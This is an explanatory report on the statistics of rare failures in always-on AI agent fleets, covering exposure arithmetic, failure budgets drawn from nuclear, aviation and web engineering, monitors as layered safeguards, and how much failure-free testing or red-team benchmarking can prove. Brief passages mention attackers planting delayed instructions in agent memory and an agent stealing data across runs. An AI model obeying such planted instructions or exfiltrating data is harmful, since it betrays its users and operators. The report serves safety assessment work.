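# How continuous, always-on operation of AI agents changes the statistics of rare failures

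## Always-on agents and how running time multiplies rare failures

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account to carry out a task step by step. Most agents start when a person gives them a task and stop when they finish it. An always-on agent keeps operating even when nobody has asked it to do anything. Timers or outside events trigger each stretch of work, and the agent carries stored memory from one stretch to the next.

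An agent that runs constantly has more chances to fail than one used occasionally. Suppose an agent does something harmful once in every billion actions, where an action is one step that affects something outside the agent, such as a command, a message or a payment. A developer who tests the agent on a million actions before release has a 99.9% chance of seeing no failures. Ten thousand copies, each taking 100 actions an hour around the clock, take a million actions every hour and a billion in six weeks. A rare failure here means a harmful behaviour that probably won't occur in an evaluation of ordinary size but that the operator of a large fleet should expect to see.

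### What an always-on agent is

OpenAI launched always-on agents called "dots" on September 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), dots "keep making progress between conversations". The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own. Each dot has its own cloud computer and runs on the model GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a launch demonstration in which a dot, without being asked, detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two meals for delivery, with prices. It waits for approval before it places the order.

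OpenAI has limited what dots can do on their own initiative. According to Keverenge, dots use read-only tools for unprompted background research, users can write rules that block certain actions or require approval for them, and users handle sensitive tasks such as changing a password themselves. Dots were first available on a few of the more expensive plans. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that, by December 2, they were available worldwide on the cheaper Plus plan and switched on by default for Enterprise customers.

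*Building always-on agents* (November 2026), a developer guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes how such an agent works. It runs on the same core loop as any other agent but has five components around that loop. An event inbox collects whatever might call for work, such as a message from another program or a finished background job. Timers wake the agent at set moments, memory carries information from one run to the next, permissions limit what the agent may do, and an outbox delivers the results. Anthropic recommends the inbox because, if every event source calls the agent directly, two events that arrive together can start competing runs, and a crash can lose an event for good.

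A run is one stretch of work, in which an event wakes the agent and it completes the task, saves a record of what happened and goes dormant until the next event. The term "always on" is therefore a little misleading. As Anthropic puts it, the agent "spends most of its time asleep", and the term describes only what the user experiences.

*Always-on assistants that are asleep most of the day* (Baeke, 2026) describes a small platform of personal agents that answer at any hour and remember last week's conversation, but run for only a few minutes a day. Between messages, the cloud service suspends each agent's virtual machine and keeps a snapshot of its disk, or of both disk and memory, so the agent's files are still there when it resumes. Baeke, who built the platform, did this to save money, because a machine that ran all day would have spent 99% of its time waiting.

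*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, offers a rival definition that does not depend on running time. It defines an always-on agent by persistence, meaning that stored preferences, permissions, credentials and unfinished commitments shape what the agent does next, whether or not it ever wakes by itself. An "episodic" agent, by contrast, discards everything at the end of a task. Under this definition, a coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions for weeks is always-on even if it only works on request. In failure statistics, it is useful to separate persistence from waking unasked, because waking unasked adds trials and memory links the trials to one another. The agents that OpenAI and Anthropic describe have both properties.

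### Rate times exposure

Let p be the probability that a single action is a failure, and N the number of actions. The number of failures to expect is the product:

expected failures = N × p

N is the exposure, the number of opportunities for a failure. Papers on agents use this multiplication for ordinary faults. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) assumes a 5% tool failure rate and projects 500 recoveries a day at 10,000 daily tasks and 5,000 at 100,000. If 2% to 5% of those failures go unreported under one common agent design, the smaller system has 10 to 25 silent failures a day.

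An expected number is an average, and for severe harms people often want to know something else, namely how likely it is that the failure happens at all. The chance that one action goes well is 1 − p. If the actions are independent, the chance that all N go well is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − exp(−Np)

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. At one failure per billion actions and several billion actions, the error is less than one part in a hundred million. When Np is well below 1, the chance of at least one failure is nearly equal to Np, so doubling the number of actions doubles the risk. Over a billion actions, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, Np equals 1 and the chance of at least one failure is 63%, not 100%.

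Suppose a fleet has 10,000 agents, and each wakes 4 times per clock hour and takes 25 actions per run. That makes 100 actions per agent-hour, where an agent-hour is one agent deployed for one clock hour, whether or not it is running. A year has 8,760 hours, so the fleet takes 8.76 billion actions a year. At one failure per billion actions, its operator should expect 8.76 failures a year, or about one every 42 days. The actual number would vary by chance, but it would be between 4 and 15 in about 96% of years.

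By comparison, in office use, where people start each of the same 10,000 agents 10 times a day on 250 working days, the agents take 625 million actions a year. The expected number of failures is 0.625, and the chance of at least one is 46%. An operator of this fleet could easily go a year or two without an incident and conclude that the agents do not fail in this way.

How much worse constant operation looks depends on the failure rate and on which quantity one reads:

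| Failure rate per action | Office use: expected failures a year | Office use: chance of at least one | Always-on: expected failures a year | Always-on: chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 6.25 | 99.8% | 87.6 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.625 | 46% | 8.76 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.0625 | 6.1% | 0.876 | 58% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.00625 | 0.6% | 0.0876 | 8.4% |

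The expected number of failures rises by a factor of 14 in every row. The chance of at least one failure rises by nearly as much in the bottom row but hardly at all in the top row, where office use already makes a failure almost certain. Always-on operation therefore matters most in practice for failures in the middle range, which probably wouldn't appear in a year of office use but probably would in a year of constant use.

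Only part of that factor of 14 comes from running time. If the office day lasts eight hours, the working year has 2,000 hours, so running for all 8,760 hours of the year multiplies exposure by about 4.4. The remaining factor of 3.2 comes from how often the agents start. A timer starts the always-on agents 4 times an hour, while the office-hours agents start 1.25 times an hour because a person has to think of a task first.

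The fleet's figures are round numbers, but they are not far from practice. OpenClaw, a program that runs personal agents, wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default, day and night, according to its documentation page *Heartbeat*. That is half as often as in the example, and under some login methods the default is one hour. Events can also wake the agent in between, with at least 30 seconds between event-driven turns, or up to 120 an hour. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed some 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Each user prompt led to about 10 actions on average and sometimes over 100, and a typical session had about four such exchanges. The example's run of 25 actions therefore falls between one exchange and a whole session. Anthropic's count includes reading files, which changes nothing outside the agent, so it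 somewhat overstates the number of actions in the stricter sense.

The example's fleet size, on the other hand, is very modest. OpenAI announced in early December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers, as the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网 reported in *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿 OpenAI新智能体Dots扩大服务范围* (2026). If one in a hundred ran an agent at the example's pace, those million agents would produce the same one-in-a-billion failure about 876 times a year.

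### What to count

Always-on agents sleep most of the time, so "hours of operation" is an ambiguous measure of exposure that could mean working hours or clock hours. If a developer measures failures per working hour in the laboratory and an operator multiplies that rate by clock hours, the operator will overstate the expected failures. For Baeke's agents, assuming "a few minutes" of work a day means five, the estimate would be 288 times too high.

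The reverse mistake, counting idle hours as evidence of safety, is more dangerous. A company might report that its 10,000 agents completed a year, or 87.6 million agent-hours, without an incident, but it could report the same if the agents had been idle the whole time.

A better unit might be active hours (hours of actual work), runs, actions, or dangerous opportunities (actions through which the harm in question could occur). The figures for the example fleet are given below, and the one for active hours is a rough estimate. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) put the median Claude Code turn at about 45 seconds. At about 10 actions per turn, a run of 25 actions would take nearly two minutes, so each agent would be active an eighth of the time.

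| Unit | Example fleet, one year | The same failure rate in this unit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 87.6 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Active hours | about 11 million | about 1 in 1.25 million |
| Runs | 350 million | 1 in 40 million |
| Actions | 8.76 billion | 1 in 1 billion |
| Irreversible actions, at 0.8% of all actions | 70 million | 1 in 8 million |

Every line describes the same 8.76 failures. The conversion is harmless as long as the agents keep working in the same pattern, but a rate can mislead when someone applies it to agents that work differently. Two hypothetical agents illustrate this.

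One agent is mostly idle. It wakes every half hour, runs a single command to check for messages, and on 47 of its 48 daily wakes goes back to sleep. On the remaining wake it does real work, taking 25 actions, one of which sends an email to a customer. The other agent wakes once a day and starts ten helpers, which run in parallel for an hour and take 100 actions each. Nearly all of these 1,000 actions change files in a scratch copy of some software, and two publish a change to the live version. Current products include helpers like these. For example, OpenAI added them to GPT-6 Pro in October 2026 so that several agents can work on different parts of one task.

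| Unit, per day | Mostly idle agent | Agent with ten helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 24 | 24 |
| Active hours, by the clock | about 0.16 | 1 |
| Active hours, added up over helpers | about 0.16 | 10 |
| Runs | 48 | 1 |
| Actions | 72 | 1,000 |
| Dangerous opportunities | 1 | 2 |

Counting clock hours gives the two agents equal exposure. Counting runs makes the idle agent look 48 times as exposed as the busy one, though 47 of its runs only check an inbox. Counting active hours ranks the agents more sensibly but understates the busy agent's exposure by a factor of ten unless someone adds the helpers' time, a weakness Anthropic acknowledges in its own measurements of how long agents work. Counting actions accounts correctly for both idle time and parallel work.

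Real agents vary as much as these invented ones, even when the model and the instructions stay the same. In *ReLiveGym*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents watch several weeks of replayed news, markets and social media on a simulated clock, and varied the mechanism that woke them. In one version the agent set how long it slept, in another it wrote a small monitoring program, and in a third it managed a list of scheduled jobs. On a task requiring early warnings of market-moving news, the model GPT-5.6 luna spent an average of $4.84 when it set its own sleep and $10.81 when it used scheduled jobs. Both versions ran for the same number of clock hours, though spending is only a proxy for activity.

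In one of the stranger trials, an agent assigned to write a daily digest worked normally for a week, slept for three weeks, and then tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day. Counting clock hours would have badly overstated its exposure. In another trial, the agent woke at every scheduled time and did nothing, so counting runs would have been just as misleading.

Actions are also easier for a model provider to count. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests from its business customers into sessions, so its study of that traffic had to use individual tool calls. But a command that deletes a temporary file and one that emails ten thousand people each count as one action. Some actions may also be left out of the count. In the *ReLiveGym* set-up where the agent writes its own watching program, that program can use the agent's tools, so it may take actions while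 the model is idle that would not appear in a log of the model's own steps.

The remaining problem with counting actions is that most of them could not do much harm. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, Anthropic judged only 0.8% irreversible, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Anthropic also had its model score groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Routine status monitoring during "heartbeat checks", which is typically most of what an always-on agent does, scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk.

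If an always-on agent adds mainly such checks, its action count may grow fourteenfold while the number of payments and outgoing messages barely changes. The simple calculation then overstates how much constant operation increases bad payments and bad messages. This seems the best objection to the headline figure of 8.76 failures, and we can address it by estimating payment failures from the number of payments instead of the total number of actions.

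Dangerous opportunities are therefore the right unit in principle, but they are hard to use alone. Somebody has to decide which actions qualify, and that depends on the harm in question. For example, a web search is reversible and poses no risk to payments, but its wording can leak a secret. Anthropic's 0.8% figure is based on a model's judgment of each call in traffic from late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half of that traffic was software engineering, so the figure may not hold for a personal assistant with access to email. The practical course is to record actions, sort them by type, and report the number per run and per agent-hour next to any rate. Anyone who wants to express a tolerable rate per hour can then convert it.

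### What the simple calculation assumes

The formulas above assume that each action has the same probability of failure, regardless of what happened before. This assumption is doubtful in at least three respects for an agent with memory.

The calculation assumes that the probability of failure, p, is the same for the first action as for the billionth. But an agent's memory six months after testing differs from its memory on the day of the test, and p may differ too. Ding and colleagues describe how an old record can override fresh evidence because nothing marks it as expired, and how an attacker can plant an instruction in an ordinary exchange that takes effect long after the attacker has gone. If p varies, we can replace Np with the sum of the individual probabilities, and as long as each is small, the chance of at least one failure is still 1 − exp(−sum). But a developer who only tested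 agents that had just started running doesn't know the probabilities for later actions.

Assigning a failure probability p to each action assumes that a single action can cause the harm, as when an agent emails the wrong person. Stealing data may require several steps, such as finding a password, copying it and sending it out. An agent that forgets everything after each run has to complete all these steps in one run, but an always-on agent could take one step this week and another next month. The risk would then depend on the order of the steps and what the agent remembers of them, as well as on the number of actions.

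Whether trials are independent affects the chance of at least one failure but not the expected number of failures, because averages add up even when trials influence one another. Copies of one model may fail together for a shared reason, and successive runs of a single agent are also linked. Jin and colleagues found that agents often chose a sleep interval at the start and kept it, with the weekly median shifting by less than an hour. In a task of predicting which posts would become popular, one agent that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5 out of 100, while others with the same model that woke every six hours scored 38. On every task, differences between repeated trials of the same model with the same wake-up mechanism accounted for the largest share of the variation in scores, and the researchers trace part of this to habits that lasted through a whole trial.

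Those habits led to poor work rather than harm, but a harmful habit could persist in the same way. The 35,040 runs that one agent in the example fleet makes in a year would then amount to far fewer independent trials. For a given average failure rate, such clustering raises the chance of a year with no failures above the formula's estimate, and it makes the bad years worse.

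## Setting a failure budget per hour of operation

The formula for expected failures also works in reverse. An operator can decide how many failures of a given severity it would tolerate over some period and divide that number by the exposure:

failure budget = tolerable number of failures ÷ exposure

The result is the highest failure rate the operator accepts for that severity of harm. The budget is still valid if failures cluster, because clustering doesn't change the expected number of failures.

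Engineers in other industries have long set limits of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the example of the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Years are a natural unit for a power plant, which runs most of the time, but they are not very informative for equipment that sits idle until an emergency.

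### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Engineers who follow IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, measure reliability in one of two ways, depending on how often a system has to act. A system that acts only when something goes wrong is in low demand mode if that happens no more than once a year, and in high demand mode if it happens more often. A system that keeps equipment in a safe state as part of normal operation is in continuous mode. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* lists burner control in furnaces and fly-by-wire flight controls as examples of continuous mode. For low demand systems, engineers measure the probability that the system fails when needed. For high demand and continuous systems, they measure dangerous failures per hour.

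Safety functions in a single installation can operate in different demand modes. ESS's *IEC61508 Overall Safety Requirements and their Allocation Document for PSS0* (2018) covers high-voltage equipment at the European Spallation Source, a neutron research facility in Sweden. One safety function cuts the voltage if somebody opens the gate to the closed area, and it is in low demand mode because this should hardly ever happen. Another, in high demand mode, cuts the voltage whenever a worker removes the access key.

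The standard has four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest:

| Safety integrity level | Low demand: probability of failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
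| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The hourly figures are 10,000 times smaller, but they are not 10,000 times stricter, because a year has 8,760 hours. A system that has to act once a year and fails one time in ten allows an accident every ten years on average. That is 1.1 accidents per 100,000 hours, close to the upper limit for level 1 in the hourly column. In low demand mode, the accident rate is the rate of emergencies multiplied by the probability that the system fails. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that in continuous mode a dangerous failure can cause an accident without a separate emergency, so the rate of dangerous failures is the accident rate.

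An always-on agent is closest to continuous mode, because a mistake such as a wrong payment does harm without anything else going wrong. A monitor that stops harmful actions only has to work when the agent attempts one, so its natural measure is the probability of failure per demand.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, limits what engineers can claim for either type. The lowest rate they can claim for a system in continuous use is one dangerous failure per billion hours. For a control system not built to safety standards, the limit is one per 100,000 hours. At that rate, the example fleet would have 876 dangerous failures a year.

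### Aviation's one in a billion

The best-known hourly budget is in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft manufacturers. Under this guidance, a "catastrophic failure condition", a fault that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people, should have an average probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour.

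While certifying Concorde, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. This gave a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all such faults together. Checking every possible fault against a shared total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion flight hours.

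The famous number is therefore a limit for each way the systems could cause a catastrophe, and the limit for all of them together is a hundred times higher. The FAA also warns that its figures are not goals for the accident rate and that a calculation alone rarely proves compliance. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, so manufacturers usually have to show that a catastrophe would require several parts to fail together.

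This method suits parts with known failure rates. For complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively, the FAA lets manufacturers rely on "development assurance", a disciplined process for finding errors in requirements, design and code. The process is more rigorous where the possible harm is worse. An agent's mistakes are more like design errors than worn-out parts. Developers can therefore take a target for agents from aviation, but they can't use aviation's calculations to show that an agent has met it, and testing for such low failure rates is very expensive.

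### Error budgets in web services

Software companies use the similar term "error budget" for a different practice, which Google's *Embracing Risk* explains. If a service has to answer 99.999% of queries in a quarter, its error budget is the remaining 0.001%, and a fault that makes 0.0002% of queries fail uses up a fifth of it. While some budget is left, developers can keep releasing new versions. When it runs out, they stop releases and work on reliability.

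Google expects its teams to use this budget. It considers it wasteful to make a service far more reliable than its target, because the team could have added features instead. That policy makes sense when the failure is a failed search, which the user can repeat. But even if 99.999% of the example fleet's actions were harmless, the fleet would still take 240 harmful actions a day.

### A budget for the example fleet

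Suppose the operator of the example fleet decides to tolerate one catastrophic failure in ten years, on average. The budget follows in three steps:

1. Over ten years, the fleet's 87.6 million agent-hours a year add up to 876 million.
2. One failure ÷ 876 million agent-hours = 1.1 failures per billion agent-hours.
3. At 100 actions per agent-hour, this equals 1.1 failures per 100 billion actions.

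The agents in the first example, which failed once per billion actions, would exceed this budget by a factor of 88 if their failures were catastrophic.

One expected failure in ten years still means a 63% chance of at least one. An operator who wants a 90% chance of a decade without a failure must reduce the expected number to about 0.105, which lowers the budget to 1.2 failures per 10 billion agent-hours.

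The hourly figure is close to aviation's, but it is stricter in one respect because it covers every kind of catastrophe the agents could cause. If ten kinds share the limit equally, each is limited to 1.1 per 10 billion agent-hours.

The budget also depends on the size of the fleet. If the operator still tolerates only one catastrophe in ten years, every tenfold increase in the number of agents cuts the permitted rate to a tenth:

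| Agents | Agent-hours a year | Budget per agent-hour | Budget per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.76 million | 1.1 in 100 million | 1.1 in 10 billion |
| 10,000 | 87.6 million | 1.1 in 1 billion | 1.1 in 100 billion |
| 100,000 | 876 million | 1.1 in 10 billion | 1.1 in 1 trillion |
| 1 million | 8.76 billion | 1.1 in 100 billion | 1.1 in 10 trillion |

An operator who grew from 10,000 agents to a million without making them safer should expect ten catastrophes a year instead of one a decade. To stay within the original limit, each agent would need a failure rate almost 90 times lower than the lowest rate HSE accepts for a single system. Nobody could credibly claim that rate for the agent alone, so other safeguards would have to provide most of the reduction.

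An hourly budget also assumes a particular pattern of work. MathPages compares two aircraft systems on ten-hour flights. One fails at a constant rate of one per billion hours, while the other fails at a rate of 20 per billion hours in the first half hour and zero afterwards. Both average one failure per billion flight hours, but on one-hour flights the second would average ten. Similarly, if an agent tends to fail just after waking, waking it eight times an hour instead of four will double its hourly failure rate.

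### Dividing the budget

Most failures are not catastrophic, and an operator can tolerate minor ones much more often. Between one severity class and the next, the FAA lowers the permitted rate by a factor of 100. The table applies the same spacing to the example fleet:

| Severity | Typical effect in aviation | FAA limit per flight hour, for each failure condition | Fleet budget per agent-hour, for all failures in the class | Failures a year in the fleet |
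|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 1.1 in 10 million | 10 |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths | 1 in 1 billion | 1.1 in 1 billion | 0.1 |

For agents, a minor failure might be a duplicate calendar entry, and a catastrophic one might be the permanent loss of a hospital's patient records. The minor budget allows ten failures per agent per year, which seems reasonable for calendar entries. Ten hazardous failures a year may be too many, and an operator can choose a different spacing between the budgets for each severity level.

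An operator could instead keep the expected harm equal across classes. Guidance from IGEM, the professional body for British gas engineers, comes close to this. It suggests a limit of one accident in 1,000 years for accidents that would kill 12 people, and one in 5,000 years for those that would kill 50. Both limits allow roughly one death per century on average. If the operator judged a hazardous failure to be a tenth as bad as a catastrophe, the same principle would permit one hazardous failure a year.

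The operator can also divide the catastrophic budget among the agent, its monitor and the means of undoing damage, such as backups or a delay before payments go out. A catastrophe then requires all three to fail:

rate of catastrophes = rate of harmful actions × chance that the monitor misses one × chance that nobody can undo it

Engineers at ESS used this kind of multiplication to decide how reliable each safety function had to be. Suppose the agents' monitor misses one harmful action in ten, and attempts to undo the damage fail one time in ten. The agents may then attempt harmful actions at up to 100 times the rate set by the catastrophic budget, or about 1.1 times per billion actions. The agents in the first example would narrowly meet this limit, with 8.76 attempts a year, of which 0.88 would get past the monitor and 0.09 would do lasting damage.

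The damage from a leaked password or a published secret can't be undone, so the last factor is 1. The fleet could then attempt only one such action a year, or 1.1 per 10 billion actions. Having a person approve each risky action may help less than hoped. HSE assumes an operator in a well-designed system fails to respond correctly one time in ten, and at best one time in 100.

These savings depend on the safeguards failing independently. ESS counts a safeguard only if it cuts the risk at least tenfold and shares no potential cause of failure with the other safeguards. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent could easily break that rule, because both might make the same mistake. The operator could not then multiply their failure rates.

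### Numerical limits for AI

No AI company or regulator appears to have adopted a limit on failures per agent-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) discussed how companies could limit the likelihood and severity of harm, as other industries do, but noted that AI companies seemed to use capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of skill that triggers extra safeguards, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues found that capability thresholds were still the usual approach, although several researchers had by then proposed tying them to numerical levels of risk.

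Capability thresholds don't account for total hours of operation, which change the most when agents are always on. A thousand agents and a million agents running the same model have the same capabilities, but at the same hourly failure rate the larger fleet will have a thousand times as many failures.

The companies' statements about acceptable risk are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. The scores cover only published commitments, so a company may have stricter limits internally. But Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders find it hard to judge an unstated tolerance or notice when a company relaxes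 it. Under a California law, large developers can be fined up to $1 million for violating their own policies, but it is unclear what counts as a violation. A numerical budget would make violations easier to identify.

Many developers judge a new model by its "marginal risk", which is how much its risk differs from that of a baseline such as their previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can rise unnoticed when the baseline keeps moving. Always-on operation makes this problem worse. If a new model fails half as often per action as the old one but takes 14 times as many actions, as in the earlier comparison with office use, it looks like an improvement when measured per action but causes seven times as many failures.

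### Failures per hour or per unit of work

The main objection to an hourly budget is that it penalises agents for being productive. Suppose one agent pays 10 invoices an hour and another pays 100, and each makes one disastrous payment per billion invoices on average. The faster agent fails ten times as often per hour, but a company with a billion invoices to pay should expect one disaster whichever agent it uses. An operator could also meet an hourly budget by adding idle agents. On this view, the fair measure is failures per unit of work, compared with the record of whoever would otherwise do the job. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

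Google's services are nearly always running somewhere in the world, so it measures reliability by the share of requests that succeed instead of hours of uptime. In aviation, people count accidents per flight, per departure or per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness prefers hours because "time of exposure to risk" relates best to people's lives. That is a good reason for passengers, who are exposed for as long as the aircraft flies, but it carries less weight for agents, since an agent can harm people who have never used it and don't know it is running.

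Supporters of an absolute limit reply that useful work doesn't make up for irreversible harm, especially when the people harmed are not the ones who benefit. Even Google does not treat all failed requests alike. If a contacts app sometimes fails to show profile pictures, its engineers fix the fault while the app keeps running, but Google considers it appropriate to shut the whole service down if the app shows one user's private contacts to another, however many requests it is handling correctly. Stelling and colleagues add that irreversible or large-scale harms leave little opportunity to learn from mistakes, which is how older industries became safer. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions where safety is critical and uncertainty is high.

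The reply is convincing for irreversible harm, but it is also an argument against a fixed hourly rate. If each agent runs 4.4 times as many hours, a constant rate per hour produces 4.4 times as many failures. A constant rate per invoice has the same problem when the number of invoices grows. Only a limit on the total number of failures over a period prevents this growth. European aviation regulators apply such a limit alongside their hourly figure. They define an "extremely improbable" failure as one that nobody expects to occur in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type (Sassofia, 2024). A million always-on agents failing at aviation's hourly rate would soon exceed that limit, because they accumulate a billion agent-hours in six weeks.

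Operators should probably use both measures. For reversible mistakes, failures per unit of work is a fair measure, and something like Google's error budget would work. For irreversible harm, the operator should start from a total, as in the calculation for the example fleet, and recalculate the hourly rate whenever the fleet grows. Under this rule, an operator that can't make its agents safer would have to stop adding them, even though some of the work the extra agents would have done, such as watching for medical emergencies, might also have prevented irreversible harm.

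A failure budget also has to specify whose agents it covers. If 100 companies each run 10,000 agents on the same model, and each tolerates one catastrophe in ten years, together they should expect ten a year, even though each company is within its budget. Only the model's developer could set a limit for all of them.

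## How much failure-free testing a low failure rate requires

An operator who has set a failure budget also needs evidence that the agents meet it. The most direct evidence is a failure-free test, in which the agents work for a long time and nobody observes a failure. This test rules out only failure rates so high that a failure would almost certainly have turned up, so it can't prove that the rate is zero. Ruling out lower rates requires a longer test.

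### The rule of three

If each of n independent trials has the same probability p of failure, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of p that would give the agent less than a 5% chance of passing. The highest value that survives is the upper bound at 95% confidence. It solves the equation (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

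The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The approximation, known as the rule of three, works even for small samples. For 20 trials it gives 15%, close to the exact figure of 14%.

Doctors have discussed the rule since 1975. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies use it to calculate an upper limit on the risk of side effects that never occurred in a trial. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied it to published reports on keyhole surgery. None of the reports mentioned a blood vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb, but the upper limit on that risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the number of patients.

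The developer in this report's first example tested an agent on a million actions and saw no failures. That result puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 3 per million actions, and at that rate the example fleet would have 26,000 failures a year. The agent's true rate was one per billion, which is 3,000 times lower. The developer could not have known this from the test, because an agent with either rate could have passed it.

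If the failure rate is constant, the upper bound on the hourly rate is 3 divided by the number of failure-free hours. Testers can add up the hours of several machines. According to *Exponential life distribution (or HPP model) tests*, a section of the reliability handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, two machines that run for 500 hours each count as much as one that runs for 1,000. But testing a thousand new agents for a day won't reveal a fault that appears only after an agent has stored months of memory.

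If the test turns up one failure, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.74, because testers now have to rule out rates that would have produced one failure or none. With two failures, it rises to 6.30. Testers may want to plan a longer test that allows one failure, because a failure-free test often rejects good agents through bad luck. An agent whose true rate is a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance of passing the failure-free test and a 92% chance of passing the longer one. Testers have to choose between the two tests in advance, because if they begin the shorter test, see a failure and then switch to the longer one, an agent exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

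Developers of safety-critical software usually have to remove every fault they find, so a failure ends the test. The software reliability researchers Littlewood and Wright examined how long the next test should be after a repair. The repaired program is a new program, so its predecessor's test record may not apply to it. Developers often fix a language model's failures by retraining it, which can change its behaviour on any input, so it seems safest to start counting failure-free operation again from zero.

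### From a failure budget to the length of a test

An operator might want to show that a deployment with exposure E will have at most m failures on average. The failure budget is then m ÷ E, and the upper bound from the test, 3 ÷ n, must not exceed it. Solving for n gives:

failure-free exposure needed = 3E ÷ m

For m = 1, testers need three times as much failure-free exposure as the deployment will have. The example fleet's budget is one catastrophic failure in ten years, so E is 100,000 agent-years. The test has to cover 300,000 agent-years, or 30 years of work by the whole fleet. To finish within a year, a developer would need 300,000 test agents, thirty times as many as it planned to deploy.

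An operator who wants a 90% chance of a decade without a catastrophe has to set m at about 0.105, which lengthens the required failure-free test to 285 years of the fleet's work. If one failure occurs during the test, even the original value of m requires 47 years of testing.

Always-on operation increases the amount of testing needed by the same factor as the number of failures. Testers need 1.9 billion failure-free actions to show that 10,000 agents in office use will have at most one failure a year, and 26 billion if the same agents run constantly.

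Less severe failures have looser budgets and are much easier to test for. The table uses the example fleet's budgets for each class of severity:

| Severity | Failures allowed a year in the fleet | Failure-free agent-hours needed | Time for 1,000 test agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 100,000 | 2,600 | 2.6 hours |
| Major | 1,000 | 263,000 | 11 days |
| Hazardous | 10 | 26 million | 3 years |
| Catastrophic | 0.1 | 2.6 billion | 300 years |

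A developer can therefore test thoroughly for duplicate calendar entries and moderately serious mistakes before release. Testing for hazardous failures is expensive but conceivable, because 10,000 agents could finish the test in under four months. Developers replace their models too often for a test lasting several decades to be useful.

### What safety benchmarks can show

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to eight published test suites for language models. Most of them contain prompts that try to provoke a harmful answer. Kaur counts each prompt as one trial and calculates how likely a model with a given harm rate is to pass without a single harmful answer:

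| True harm rate | 313 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts | Prompts needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.3% | 0.5% | nearly 0 | nearly 0 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | nearly 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96.9% | 94.9% | 81.1% | nearly 0 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

The three smaller sizes are those of the real suites StrongREJECT, AdvBench and SafetyBench. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would probably pass the first two and would have about a one in eight chance of passing the third. None of the eight suites has the 2,995 prompts needed to bring that chance below 5%. SafetyBench, the largest, consists of multiple-choice questions and doesn't measure harmful behaviour directly, so Kaur's figures for it only illustrate what a test of that size could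 show.

For common harms, a failure-free test is strong evidence. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the model has a certain harm rate and that its rate is half as high. When the higher rate is 1 in 100, a failure-free test of 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the lower rate by 14. When the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, the same result multiplies them by only 1.3.

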